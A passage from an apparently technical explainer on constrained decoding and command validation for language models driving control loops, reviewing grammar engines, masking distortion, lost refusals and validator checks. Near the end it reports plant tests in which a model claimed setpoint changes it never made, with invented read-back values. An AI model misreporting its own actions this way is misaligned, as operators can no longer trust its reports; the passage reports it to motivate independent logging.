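| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | under 1% | not reported |

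For simple function calls, even a very small model without restriction was right 90% of the time. The engines made far more difference on the large schemas. OpenAI and Gemini ran their own, stronger models, so their rows aren't directly comparable with the others. Their figures are low mostly because they rejected schemas. When OpenAI accepted a large schema, the output was always valid.

For a control loop, it is safer for an engine to reject a schema than to accept it and enforce only part of it. Rejection happens before the loop starts, but partial enforcement may go unnoticed for months. Geng and colleagues tested for both failures with the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. XGrammar had compile errors in 3 categories but let invalid data through in 38. Outlines had compile errors in 42 and let invalid data through in 8. Guidance let invalid data through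 in one. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, which develops Guidance, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Guidance was also the fastest, needing 6.4 milliseconds per token on function calls, compared with 15.4 for the unrestricted model and about 30 for both llama.cpp and Outlines. It was faster than the unrestricted model because it doesn't run the model when only one continuation is possible. In the tank command, everything except the heater level and the valve position is fixed text that Guidance could fill in without running the model.

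At these speeds, a 16-token command takes less than half a second with any of the three engines. Compiling the schema can take longer. Outlines took a median of 3.5 seconds to compile a function-call schema, over a third of the tank's ten-second cycle, while the other engines took about a tenth of a second or less. Compiling the schema once, before the loop starts, keeps this delay out of the control cycle.

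### Engines and providers in 2026

The restriction slows generation less in newer software. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that JSON-constrained decoding in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reduced the number of tokens produced per second by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. The paper had predicted a factor of at least 2.

In *STAGE* (2026), XGrammar compiled 798 of 851 test schemas (94%). The other 53 used features it didn't support, such as requiring a number to be a multiple of a given value. A tank contract that allowed heater levels only in steps of 5 could fail to compile for this reason, although the builder could list the 21 allowed levels instead.

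In *XGrammar-2* (2026), restricting Llama-3.1-70B's function calls to their schemas raised the share that fitted from 52% to 100%, and the share that were correct from 46% to 86%. The remaining 14% fitted their schemas but were still incorrect.

OpenAI's older JSON mode guarantees only valid JSON, while its Structured Outputs mode also enforces the schema. For example, `{"heater": "forty"}` is valid JSON but violates a schema that requires a number. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that a grammar built from the schema did better in its tests than a general JSON grammar, which did better than no restriction.

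Anthropic released its mode as a beta in November 2025 and made it generally available in February 2026, according to *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). A related feature, described in Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, applies the same restriction to function calls. Several details of the service affect control loops:

- It doesn't enforce minimum and maximum values. A raw schema containing them causes an error. Most of Anthropic's software libraries remove the limits from the schema and put them in the field's description, where the model can ignore them. Some of these libraries then check the answer against the original limits. A builder who wants the service itself to block a heater level of 140 can list the permitted numbers.
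- It writes required fields before optional ones. An optional field for an explanation would therefore come after the command, too late to influence it, even if the schema puts it first.
- A field that asks for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead.
- It compiles each new schema on first use, with a limit of 180 seconds, and keeps the result for 24 hours after the last use.

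The 24-hour limit could delay a control loop that uses a second schema for an unusual state, such as the tank's valve being locked shut. If that schema was last used during a repair a week ago, the service has to compile it again when the loop needs it. According to OpenAI's launch post, new schemas cause a similar delay, usually under 10 seconds but up to a minute for complex ones. A daily test request with each schema would keep Anthropic's copies available.

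These services also change. In another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that the service began to reject schemas it had previously accepted. The Gemini figures in *JSONSchemaBench* are from early 2025, probably too old to describe Google's current service.

### Robot commands

Yi and colleagues use constrained decoding to let a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, control a robot arm directly. The model looks at pictures from the arm's cameras and writes one line per movement, such as

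`0|+0.00,+0.00,+1.00,+6.00|+0.00,+0.00,+1.00,-45.00|+1.00`

This line means that the task is unfinished and the gripper should move 6 cm forward, turn 45 degrees and open fully. The grammar requires four fields, with a sign and two decimal places on every number after the first field, and permits the end token only after the last decimal.

In LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, a fine-tuned model with 0.8 billion parameters succeeded in 83.3% of attempts with the grammar and 72.7% without it. The rate of malformed lines was probably much lower than this gap suggests, because each attempt involves many movements. If an attempt took 100 movements and any malformed line ruined it, a rate of 0.14% per line would be enough to explain the gap.

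The grammar restricts only the form of the line, so it would accept a gripper opening of `+7.00`, although the scale runs from 0 to 1. It also allows any number of digits before the decimal point, so it doesn't limit the length of the line.

*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the restriction to the order of actions. A household robot can't put a plate into a closed dishwasher, however well formed the command is. To rule out such commands, the automaton must track whether the dishwasher is open and what the robot is holding. Combining this with the grammar for the text multiplies the number of states in one by the number in the other. For a typical task, the combined automaton would have about 350 million states and need 107 terabytes of memory.

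Meta-Ctrl uses two automata instead. One reads tokens and ensures that each action is well formed. The other reads whole actions, such as opening the dishwasher, and updates the state of the room. Together they have about 57,000 states and need 1.6 gigabytes.

Meta-Ctrl also looks ahead. A plain mask removes tokens that can't lead to a valid plan, but it ignores how likely a valid ending is after each of the others. If $\alpha$ is the set of rules, Meta-Ctrl weights each token $x_t$ by the estimated probability that the finished plan will satisfy them:

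$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \alpha) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot p(\alpha \mid x_{\le t})$$

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on 342 simulated household tasks.

| Method | Plans that ran to the end | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Text grammar only | 97.3% | 1.4% |
| Both automata, plain mask | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Both automata with lookahead | 97.7% | 90.4% |
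| Search through the action rules, no language model | 93.1% | 83.8% |

With the text grammar alone, nearly every plan ran but almost none achieved anything, because the model tended to produce the shortest well-formed plan. The last row shows that most of the success comes from the action rules, since the language model added about seven percentage points to the success rate of a search program using the same rules. A builder who can write such rules should therefore test a conventional planner as well.

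On a real robot arm, Meta-Ctrl produced a valid plan in all 60 trials and completed the task in 51. Llama 3 8B without restrictions produced 3 valid plans and completed 2 tasks. Meta-Ctrl's nine failures came from errors in perception or in carrying out the movement.

The guarantee holds only for the rules as written and the state as the robot perceives it. If the camera reports a closed dishwasher as open, a plan can follow the rules and still fail. The rules can also be too strict. In another simulator, they rejected 17% of the plans that the benchmark lists as correct. When the rules make a task impossible, Meta-Ctrl falls back to the text grammar alone, the setting that reached the goal in 1.4% of tasks in the results above. A control loop would need to treat this fallback as a rejection.

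Some systems described as "grammar-constrained" check the output after the model writes it, rather than blocking tokens during generation. Huo, Gnanasambandam and Zhang (2026), in *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models*, let a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B answer freely, check the answer against a grammar and prompt the model again if the answer fails. On 66 spoken-style commands for robots, exact matches with the reference rose from 24 to 32. But 16 commands still ended as an empty list of actions, compared with 17 failures for the fine-tuned model alone. Because an empty list is valid JSON, guaranteeing valid JSON doesn't ensure that the robot gets an action to perform.

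### Enforcing meaning as well as form

In *AGDECODE*, Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026) try to enforce rules that no automaton of reasonable size could represent. They test this on C programs. The expression `16 / num` is valid C, but it fails if `num` is zero, and whether `num` can be zero depends on what the program did earlier.

AGDecode attaches values to the parts of the grammar, such as the known facts about each variable, and rules for computing those values. It represents the unwritten part of the program as a gap. For each proposed token, it turns the rules into logical formulas and uses an external solver, Z3, to check whether any way of filling the gap would satisfy them. If no way of filling it would, AGDecode blocks the token.

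The guarantee therefore depends on the solver giving an answer, but with CodeLlama-13B on 77 programming tasks, 22% to 25% of queries reached the five-second limit. AGDecode can treat an unanswered query as a rejection, which is safe but may block good tokens, or it can accept the token, which a later query may show to be right or wrong. The experiments used the second option, but AGDecode can't yet go back and replace a token that turns out to be wrong. Maghera and colleagues report the solver's timings but not how many of the finished programs were safe.

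Approving a token typically took one to two seconds, and rejecting one took one or two milliseconds. At that pace, a 16-token tank command would need 16 to 32 seconds of solving. Queries about the tank would be quicker because its physics is far simpler than a C program, but the tank doesn't need a solver. Ordinary code can calculate the highest safe heater level with the earlier formula and build a grammar that excludes anything higher.

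### Choosing a menu, a schema or a grammar

The choice depends mainly on the shape of the commands.

| Restriction | Suitable commands | Example | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | A few separate actions | Off, hold, warm, full | The wrong item |
| Schema | A fixed set of fields | The tank command, building setpoints | Wrong values, and any limits the engine ignores |
| Context-free grammar | Nested commands of varying length | A rover's route with steps inside steps | Well-formed steps in an impossible order |
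| Grammar with action rules | Plans in which each step changes what is possible | A household robot | Wrong rules or a wrong view of the room |

A fixed list of allowed outputs is the easiest constraint to enforce. If each item is a single token, the software only has to restrict the model's choice of one token, and no engine has to compile a grammar or schema.

A schema is enough for the tank. It can put the valve field first and list the permitted heater levels, which works even if the provider ignores numerical limits. If a local engine compiles quickly, the code can rebuild the grammar in every cycle with the current heater limit. A hosted service would have to compile another schema for each new limit, so it is more practical to keep one schema and check the limit after generation.

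## Checking whether forced validity makes the commands worse

Constrained decoding can turn an output that the parser would have rejected into a well-formed but wrong command, which the control loop then carries out instead of using its fallback. Whether constrained decoding is an improvement depends on how many of the outputs it makes valid are good commands.

### How masking can change the choice

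Suppose the tank's grammar accepts only the four heater levels from the menu described earlier: 0, 15, 40 and 100. The tank is at 88 °C, and the model writes numbers one digit at a time. Without the grammar, it would most likely answer 10. Its answer would begin with `1` 90% of the time and with `0` 10% of the time. Only 1% of the answers that begin with `1` are valid, because nearly all of them are 10, which isn't on the menu. Of the answers that begin with `0`, 90% are valid.

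Both digits can still lead to a valid command, so masking leaves them at 90% and 10%. After `10`, however, the only token the grammar permits is another `0`. The heater goes to 100%, which takes the water above its limit in one step. Without the mask, the model would have written `10`, and the validator would have rejected it.

The fair comparison is with the valid answers the model would have written freely. Among those, the share that begin with `1` is

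$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.009}{0.099} \approx 9\%$$

Masking gives these answers 90%, about ten times their 9% share of valid answers without masking. The other 91% of unmasked valid answers switch the heater off, a sensible command at 88 °C. The example is extreme, since a prompt that listed the menu would make 10 an unlikely answer. A grammar that accepted every whole number from 0 to 100 would also prevent the problem.

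Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give a formula for the distortion. They call the total probability of the permitted tokens at step $t$ the feasible mass, $\alpha_t$. If the model would write a valid output $z$ with probability $p(z)$, masking changes this to

$$q(z) = \frac{p(z)}{\prod_t \alpha_t}$$

No $\alpha_t$ is greater than 1, so masking never makes a valid output less likely. All the probability it adds to valid outputs comes from invalid ones. If 2% of the model's free outputs would break the grammar, masking can therefore change at most 2% of the loop's decisions. In the menu example, about 90% of free outputs are invalid, so masking could change up to about 90% of decisions. This limit holds only if the prompt and sampling settings stay the same and the masked outputs run to completion.

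### Ways to correct the distortion

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, which means generating outputs without constraints and discarding invalid ones until a valid one appears. This exactly preserves the model's relative probabilities among valid outputs. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes the method and its inefficiency. It would take about ten attempts on average in the menu example, but only 1.02 for a model with 2% invalid outputs.

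Grammar-aligned decoding makes the same correction during generation. Like Meta-Ctrl's lookahead, it multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model would then finish with a valid output. For the menu, this gives `1` a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 and `0` a weight of 0.1 × 0.9, which are the terms in the fraction above. The chance of a valid ending is hard to compute because it depends on every possible continuation. The ASAp algorithm estimates it using the dead ends recorded from earlier samples.

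ASAp is too slow for most control loops. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took 16.6 seconds per output on a set of small grammars, compared with 3.0 seconds for plain masking. On a full grammar for database queries, one output took about 84 minutes. SHIM, the method the paper proposes, trains a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs to predict from the parser's current state whether an output will end up valid. The simpler of its two full versions averaged 2.5 seconds per output, and its outputs followed the language model's own distribution as closely as masking did, or more closely, for 12 of 14 grammars. Following that distribution closely can still produce bad commands if the language model tends to generate them.

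Other methods trade accuracy for speed or change the model itself. After an invalid token, plain masking goes back one step and ASAp starts again from the beginning, while *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) goes back a variable distance between the two. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask on and rewards good complete outputs. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) shows that the same distortion occurs with speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by checking several proposed tokens at once.

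There is some evidence that lookahead improves plans as well as probabilities. In the household-robot experiments described earlier, more plans reached their goal when Meta-Ctrl added lookahead to a plain mask.

Reddy and colleagues take a different approach, called draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first writes an unconstrained draft, then writes the final output under the mask with the draft in its context. Having just worked out an answer, the model is more likely to continue with the required format, so the mask has less to change. In one of their examples, the task is to solve $3(2x-1)=81$ for $x$, and the schema has only an answer field. The model output 27, the value of $2x-1$, under the mask alone, but output the correct answer, 14, when it wrote a draft first.

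Across six models and four sets of problems, drafting raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from 32.9% to 43.5%. The gain was largest for small models. On school mathematics, a 1-billion-parameter model's score rose from 15.2% to 39.0%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 86.4% to 95.2%. Part of the gain may come from the extra text the model could use to reason, and the model would need time within the control loop to generate it.

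### Does the loss come from the request or the mask?

Asking for JSON in the prompt may make answers worse even without masking. Researchers disagree about how much of the loss comes from the prompt and how much from the masking.

The dispute goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models on reasoning and classification tasks. It compared free-form answers, answers given under instructions to use a format, and answers in JSON mode, which forces valid JSON. Reasoning usually got worse as the restriction became stricter. In one puzzle, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode put the answer before its reasoning every time, so the reasoning couldn't help. Classification often did as well or better in JSON mode, perhaps because the restriction removed irrelevant answers. Choosing a valve position is similar to the classification tasks, and working out a plan is similar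 to the reasoning tasks.

They also tested GPT-4o-mini, which scored 94.6% on school mathematics in free text, 87.2% with format instructions and 91.7% with a fully enforced schema. Enforcing the format lowered the score less than asking for it did, which suggests that the request caused much of the drop.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of masking. They ran six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats, using the same prompt with and without masking. Requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it without masking. Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while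 accuracy changed little, from 57.3% to 55.7%.

Reddy and colleagues made a similar comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, describing the JSON format in the prompt lowered their six models' scores by 3.1 points on average, and masking lowered them by a further 19.7. In Lee and colleagues' JSON results on the same problems, the request lowered scores by 6.6 points and masking by another 4.3. Masking therefore has a larger effect on mathematics in JSON than the overall average of 1.6 points suggests, but the two studies' estimates of that effect still differ widely.

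Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap. Lee and colleagues found that automatic comparison missed correct answers written in different notation, which exaggerated the loss, so they used another language model to judge the answers. Reddy and colleagues also tested older models. Settling the question would require testing the same models with both procedures.

More important for a control loop, Reddy and colleagues' 19.7 points include correct answers in an unusable format. If we count only answers that were both correct and valid, their six models averaged 27.6% with the prompt alone and 29.0% with masking. Masking therefore did not reduce the share of usable answers on average, but it changed the type of failure. Without masking, the 7-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers to 28.8% of the problems, which is the most that could have been valid but wrong. With masking, 56.4%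 of its answers were wrong, and essentially all of them would have passed a format check.

In Lee and colleagues' tests without masking, three recent closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano) each did slightly better on average with a format than in free text. With masking, GPT-5.4-nano still did well in JSON but lost 59 points on mathematics in XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as a promise to solve the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training covered only JSON. Builders using a hosted model would do well to choose the format its provider supports best.

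### When the model has no room to spare

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that requiring a format hurts performance when the problem already takes up most of a model's capacity. Fan tested JSON instructions on hard mathematics problems, without grammar masking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in free text and 88.7% in JSON, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o-mini from 62.3% to 34.3%. A long prompt that asked for the same information in prose did much less harm, leaving Haiku at 80.7%, so the prompt's length wasn't the main cause of the drop.

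Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku, and Fan's results agree when the model has enough tokens and a simple schema. Fan's original schema was long, and 49% of Haiku's JSON answers hit a limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, Haiku scored 84.0%. With a short schema that had one field for reasoning, it scored 90.3%.

A higher limit didn't help GPT-4o-mini, which had never reached the old one, but the short schema brought its score back to 58.3%, close to its 59.0% in free text. GPT-4o scored 58.7% with the short schema but only 17.0% with a schema that had room for just the answer. When a control command takes several steps of reasoning, a schema with no room for that reasoning could therefore do more harm than the JSON format itself.

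"Spare capacity" is hard to measure in advance. Sonnet and Haiku solved almost the same share of problems in free text, so accuracy alone would not have predicted Haiku's fall. Fan points instead to answer length. On problems both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665. It is also uncertain whether Sonnet is unaffected, because it scored 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the test with the long schema. Fan attributes this fall to a change in the hosted service. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on harder problems, but this difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.09$).

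### Valid but wrong answers from small models

A builder running a small model on local hardware has the most to gain from constrained decoding, and possibly the most to lose. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and measured how often they gave an answer that fitted the schema but was wrong. In the terms used here, this is the valid-but-wrong rate:

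$$\text{valid-but-wrong rate} = \frac{\text{outputs that meet the contract but are wrong}}{\text{all requests}}$$

On simple arithmetic, logic and tracking problems, enforcing a schema with only an answer field raised validity from 61.5% to 100%. Answer accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and the share of answers that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The share that were both valid and correct hardly changed (12.0% and 11.0%), as in Reddy and colleagues' results. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate under the schema.

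Ray's calendar test is closer to issuing a command. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had to book meetings by filling in a JSON object. With the prompt alone, all 200 objects fitted the schema and 91.5% were correct. Enforcing the schema left all 200 valid but cut the share that were correct to 48.0%. Almost all the errors were in the meeting's length, such as booking a 30-minute meeting for 180 minutes.

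This result is puzzling because masking can't change an output that the grammar already permits. If the prompts were the same, the grammar must have blocked something that the validator accepted, such as a different field order or different spacing. The calendar test therefore shows a risk in the whole software setup. A builder can check for this problem by running saved valid outputs through the grammar to see whether it accepts all of them.

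*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) found that constraints made small models more accurate. Chavan tested five models on 14 tasks that covered writing JSON objects, following schemas, calling functions, and extracting data from texts such as receipts. Each model did each task without constraints and with each of two constrained-decoding engines, Outlines and XGrammar, always picking the most likely token. Both engines raised every model's validity to 100%.

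| Model | Valid, unrestricted | Valid, either engine | Content score, unrestricted | Content score, Outlines | Content score, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 87.1% | 92.9% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.1% | 92.9% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.7% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 92.9% | 100% | 92.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |

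The engines helped because many of the errors were only in format. On a receipt, two models wrote prices as text, such as `"4.98"`. The mask forced them to write numbers, and the numbers were right. On the tank, the same restriction would turn `"40"` into 40. Ray's problems required the model to work out an answer, which a mask can't do.

Chavan concludes that valid output can still be wrong in meaning, and that this gap depends on the model's size. On one task the model had to search the web and then send an email. The smallest model called only the search function, with or without a constraint, and the schema accepted this because it required only one call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

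The evidence for an effect of model size is weak. The study had only 14 tasks, so a validity of 78.6% means that three outputs failed. The smallest model's remaining gap of 5.7 points under XGrammar comes entirely from the missing email, because scoring 0.2 instead of 1 on one task lowers the average by that amount. The study is good evidence that a schema can fix types but can't supply a missing action. Showing how the gap changes with model size would take many more tasks.

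### Losing the option to decline

Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calls, where a restriction determines which answers the model can give as well as how it writes them. The same is true of restrictions on control commands. The answer most at risk may be the one that declines to act, such as the tank's `cannot_decide`.

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this with three Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean. Each request came with ten tools. For 200 requests one of the tools was suitable, and for another 200 none was, so the right answer was "None". The grammar allowed only the ten tool names and "None". Compared with free generation, the grammar increased correct tool choices in all six combinations of model and language, but it lowered the share of correct refusals in five. Four of those drops were statistically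 clear, and the largest was from 65.0% to 35.5%.

A third condition, which used no grammar but stopped the model at the end of its first line, helped explain the results. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered correct refusals by 20.0 points and adding the grammar raised them by 19.5, so a comparison without this condition would have shown almost no effect. Across the study, adding the grammar turned 698 responses that were wrong with early stopping alone into correct refusals. In 545 of these cases, the response without the grammar had contained no readable answer, so the grammar mostly corrected the format.

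Refusals fell even though "None" was always in the grammar. Masking can't make a permitted output less likely, so the model must have been going to word the lost refusals differently, for example as a sentence explaining that no tool was suitable. When the grammar blocked that sentence, the model named a tool instead. The tank's model might likewise begin "The temperature reading is missing", and the mask would steer it to a heater level. It is therefore worth reading the refusals the model writes without the mask before choosing the permitted wording, and then testing that wording on states where declining is right.

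### How often valid outputs contain wrong values

Larger models also return valid objects with wrong contents. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from text into JSON. The best model for each kind of source got 83.0% of the values right for ordinary text, 67.2% for text scanned from images and 23.7% for meeting transcripts. The output of GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, fitted the schema in 99.3% of cases, but only 46.9% of its objects had every value correct.

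These figures don't show that enforcing a schema causes errors, because there was no comparison with free generation. The scoring was also strict, counting "United States" as wrong where the reference had "American" and correct items as wrong if they were out of order. Still, the decline from short texts to long transcripts is relevant to a control loop whose model reads operators' logs. A few labelled sensor readings, as in the tank prompt, should be far easier to copy correctly.

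### Testing the effect in a particular loop

Most of these studies used mathematics, puzzles, extraction or tool choice, and none of them ran a control loop in which one command affects the next state. The closest evidence comes from the robot-arm experiments described earlier, where a grammar raised the success rate. A builder therefore has to measure the effect in their own loop, and can do so in four steps:

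1. Collect test states for which ordinary code or an expert can say which commands are acceptable. Include some where the right response is to decline.
2. Run the same prompt on every state with and without the mask.
3. If time allows, add a version in which the model reasons freely before it writes the command under the mask.
4. Report validity, correctness and the valid-but-wrong rate separately for each version, and count refusals in their own row.

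Here are invented results for 1,000 tank states.

| Result | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 930 | 940 |
| Valid but wrong | 20 | 38 |
| Declined | 20 | 22 |
| Invalid | 30 | 0 |

Masking raises the share of right commands from 93% to 94%, so a report that gave only validity and accuracy would favour it. But it also nearly doubles the valid-but-wrong rate, from 2.0% to 3.8%. Of the 30 outputs that would have gone to the fallback, 10 became right commands, 18 became wrong ones and 2 became refusals. If $G$ is the benefit of a right command over the fallback and $H$ is the harm of a wrong one, masking is worthwhile here only if

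$$10G > 18H$$

If the fallback holds the tank at a safe temperature, $G$ is small, and at 88 °C $H$ could be large. In that case, leaving the mask off and rejecting the 30 invalid outputs would be better. If the fallback shuts down an expensive process, the mask may be the better choice. Checking each command's physical effects would also affect this choice by catching some of the 18 wrong commands.

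The version that reasons first is the most promising remedy, because it helped in most of these studies even though their explanations of the cause differ. Lee and colleagues compared it with a single formatted answer in 72 combinations of model, task and format. Writing a free answer and then reformatting it significantly improved accuracy in 42 of them and reduced it in 2. Switching on the model's built-in reasoning improved it in 43 and reduced it in 11. Reformatting can introduce errors, as Tam and colleagues saw with Llama 3 8B, so the test should score the final command, not the draft.

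The draft also has to fit the deadline. At 50 tokens a second, 200 tokens of reasoning take 4 seconds and a 16-token command takes about 0.3, which leaves more than 5 seconds of the tank's cycle. If the draft reaches its token limit, the model can still produce a valid command under the mask, but from unfinished reasoning. The loop should therefore treat a cut-off draft as a rejection, even when the command is valid.

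## Validating a command before it reaches the actuator

A command that fits the schema can still be late, impossible in the system's current state, or dangerous. The validator checks for these faults after the model finishes writing the command and before the actuator receives it. Because the validator is ordinary code, developers can test it without running a language model.

### The checks in order

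Here is a validator for the tank heater. It includes one new limit, invented for this example, which allows the heater level to rise by at most 50 percentage points from one command to the next.

```
function handle(text, request):
    command = strict_parse(text)                        # 1 parse
    if command is none:            return reject("not one JSON object")
    if command is cannot_decide:   return declined()
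    if not fits_schema(command):                        # 2 schema
        return reject("wrong fields or types")
    heater = command.heater_pct
    valve  = command.inlet_valve
    if valve not in ["open", "closed"]:                 # 3 permitted action
        return reject("no such action")
    if not (0 <= heater <= 100):                        # 4 range and units
        return reject("out of range")
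    if valve == "closed" and heater > 20:               # 5 agreement of fields
        return reject("too much heat for a closed valve")
    if now() - request.measured_at > 10 seconds:        # 6 age of measurement
        return reject("measurement too old")
    state = read_sensors()
    if heater - state.last_heater > 50:                 # 7 size of change
        return reject("rise too large")
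    if state.valve_locked and valve != state.valve:     # 8 present state
        return reject("valve locked")
    allowed = heater_limit(state.temperature, valve)    # 9 physical effect
    return write(min(heater, allowed), valve)
```

The order of the checks matters because the later ones rely on the earlier ones. Comparing `"forty"` with 100 could crash the program, and predicting the next temperature requires a number in range and a current reading. The log also records which check failed first, so invalid outputs can be counted by class.

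The first check can let bad commands through. Python's standard JSON parser keeps the last of two fields with the same name, so it reads `{"heater_pct": 10, "heater_pct": 90}` as 90 without raising an error. By default it also accepts `NaN` ("not a number"), which is not valid JSON. Every size comparison with NaN is false, so code that rejects a level only if it is below 0 or above 100 lets NaN through. The pseudocode instead checks that the level is between 0 and 100, which rejects NaN.

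The schema's whole-number rule rejects 0.4, but it accepts a 1 even when the model is using a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is full power. No range check can catch this error, so the best protection is to put the unit in the field's name, as `heater_pct` does.

The code measures a command's age from the time of the sensor reading. If the reading was already 6 seconds old when the software built the prompt and the reply takes 5 seconds, the command is 11 seconds old, which is too late. The code then reads the sensors again for the remaining checks, because a technician may have locked the valve in the meantime.

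The limit on changes in heater power applies only to increases. If it also applied to decreases, a heater at full power could drop only to 50% in one step, and the water would warm by another 1.4 °C after the model had output a command for zero power.

### One write path for every command

Limits on change work only if one function handles every command. Suppose the control loop and an operator's screen can both write to the heater. Each could raise the level by 40 points within the same ten seconds and pass its own check, although the total rise would be 80. Commands from the model, the fallback and the operator should therefore all go through the same function, and only that function should have permission to write to the heater.

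Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested this arrangement on real equipment, a desiccant plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Language models changed the plant's setpoints through a single safety layer with four checks:

1. Is this setpoint on the list allowed for the run?
2. Is the value in its permitted range?
3. Has a person written to the plant recently?
4. Does the change respect the limits on step size, hourly change, total change and waiting time?

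If a command passed, the layer wrote the value, read it back from the plant and logged it. It also logged refused commands. The tank's validator has no equivalent of the third check, but a plant with human operators needs it, because otherwise the model could undo an operator's adjustment a few seconds later.

In 14 live runs, 61 commands reached the layer and it refused 25. Fifteen of these named a setpoint that was not allowed in that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The 41% refusal rate is partly due to the test design, because the models were given the goal but not which setpoint they could change or by how much, and had to learn this from the refusals. Eleven of the 15 commands that named a forbidden setpoint tried to change the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation recommends adjusting together with one of the permitted setpoints.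 A model with good knowledge of a plant may therefore send more forbidden commands if it isn't given the limits.

The models brought the air into the target range in 12 of the 14 runs, and every setpoint change went through the layer. However, the limits can interfere with a task. In the temperature runs, the goal was to raise the chamber temperature by 0.6 °C, but the limit on total change allowed only about 0.5 °C. The models could still succeed because the target range began at 0.3 °C.

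A write path can't detect a command that the model never sends. In one run, the model issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while its messages reported five setpoint changes, four of them with invented read-back values. In at least four of the 14 runs, Joo and Kim found reports of changes that had not happened. The write-path log is therefore the only reliable record of what the loop did, and an alarm should sound if no command arrives for too long.

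### Rejecting, repairing and clamping

When a command fails a check, the code can reject it, repair it or clamp its value to the nearest permitted one. Repair and clamping keep the loop running on the model's decision, but the code may misread that decision. The table shows five outputs for the tank at 88 °C.

| Output | Repair or clamp | Command | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct command in a code fence | Strip the fence | Unchanged | None |
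| `"heater_pct": "10"` | Convert text to a number | 10% | None |
| `Keep it under 65. I suggest 10.` | Take the first number | 65% | The water warms to 90.0 °C instead of cooling to 87.8 °C |
| `{"heater_pct": 10`, cut off by the length limit | Close the brace | 10% | The model may have been about to write 100, and the valve position is missing |
| `"heater_pct": 140` | Clamp to the range | 100% | The model may have meant 14 or 40 |

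The first two repairs are safe because each output has only one possible reading. The other three require a guess, and each guess produces a well-formed number that passes the range check. The error in the third row is the same as when the parser read 72 °C as a heater level, but this time the wrong command uses up the whole remaining margin. Repaired outputs should also go through all the later checks and still count as invalid in the invalid-output rate.

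Clamping suits commands that are clear but too strong. A heater level of 140 suggests that the model has misinterpreted the contract, so the tank's validator rejects it at the range check. A level of 80 is clear but too high at 88 °C, so the last check can reduce it. If fields depend on one another, the code must rerun the earlier checks after clamping. In Rosenthal's distillation column, for example, lowering the top purity target could put it below the bottom target.

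*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (Shi, 2026) describes a filter that limits a green light to between 10 and 45 seconds. If the language model recommends a longer extension, the filter shortens it to the maximum. If the model's answer doesn't fit the schema, the system uses the choice of a conventional controller. The paper gives rule violation rates of 0% with the filter and 4.8% without it, but Shi labels these results as illustrative and says that real simulation output should replace them, so they are not evidence of the filter's effect.

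Repair can also be reasonable when the model's output only steers another program. In *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (Wadayama, 2026), a language model helps divide a simulated radio transmitter's power among eight channels. It gives each channel a weight and may propose a total power budget, and a conventional optimiser then sets the power levels. The code replaces negative weights with zero, divides the weights by their sum, and clamps the budget to a safe range. If every weight is zero, it uses equal weights.

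The code then smooths the result by mixing the new weights $\hat{w}$ with the old ones:

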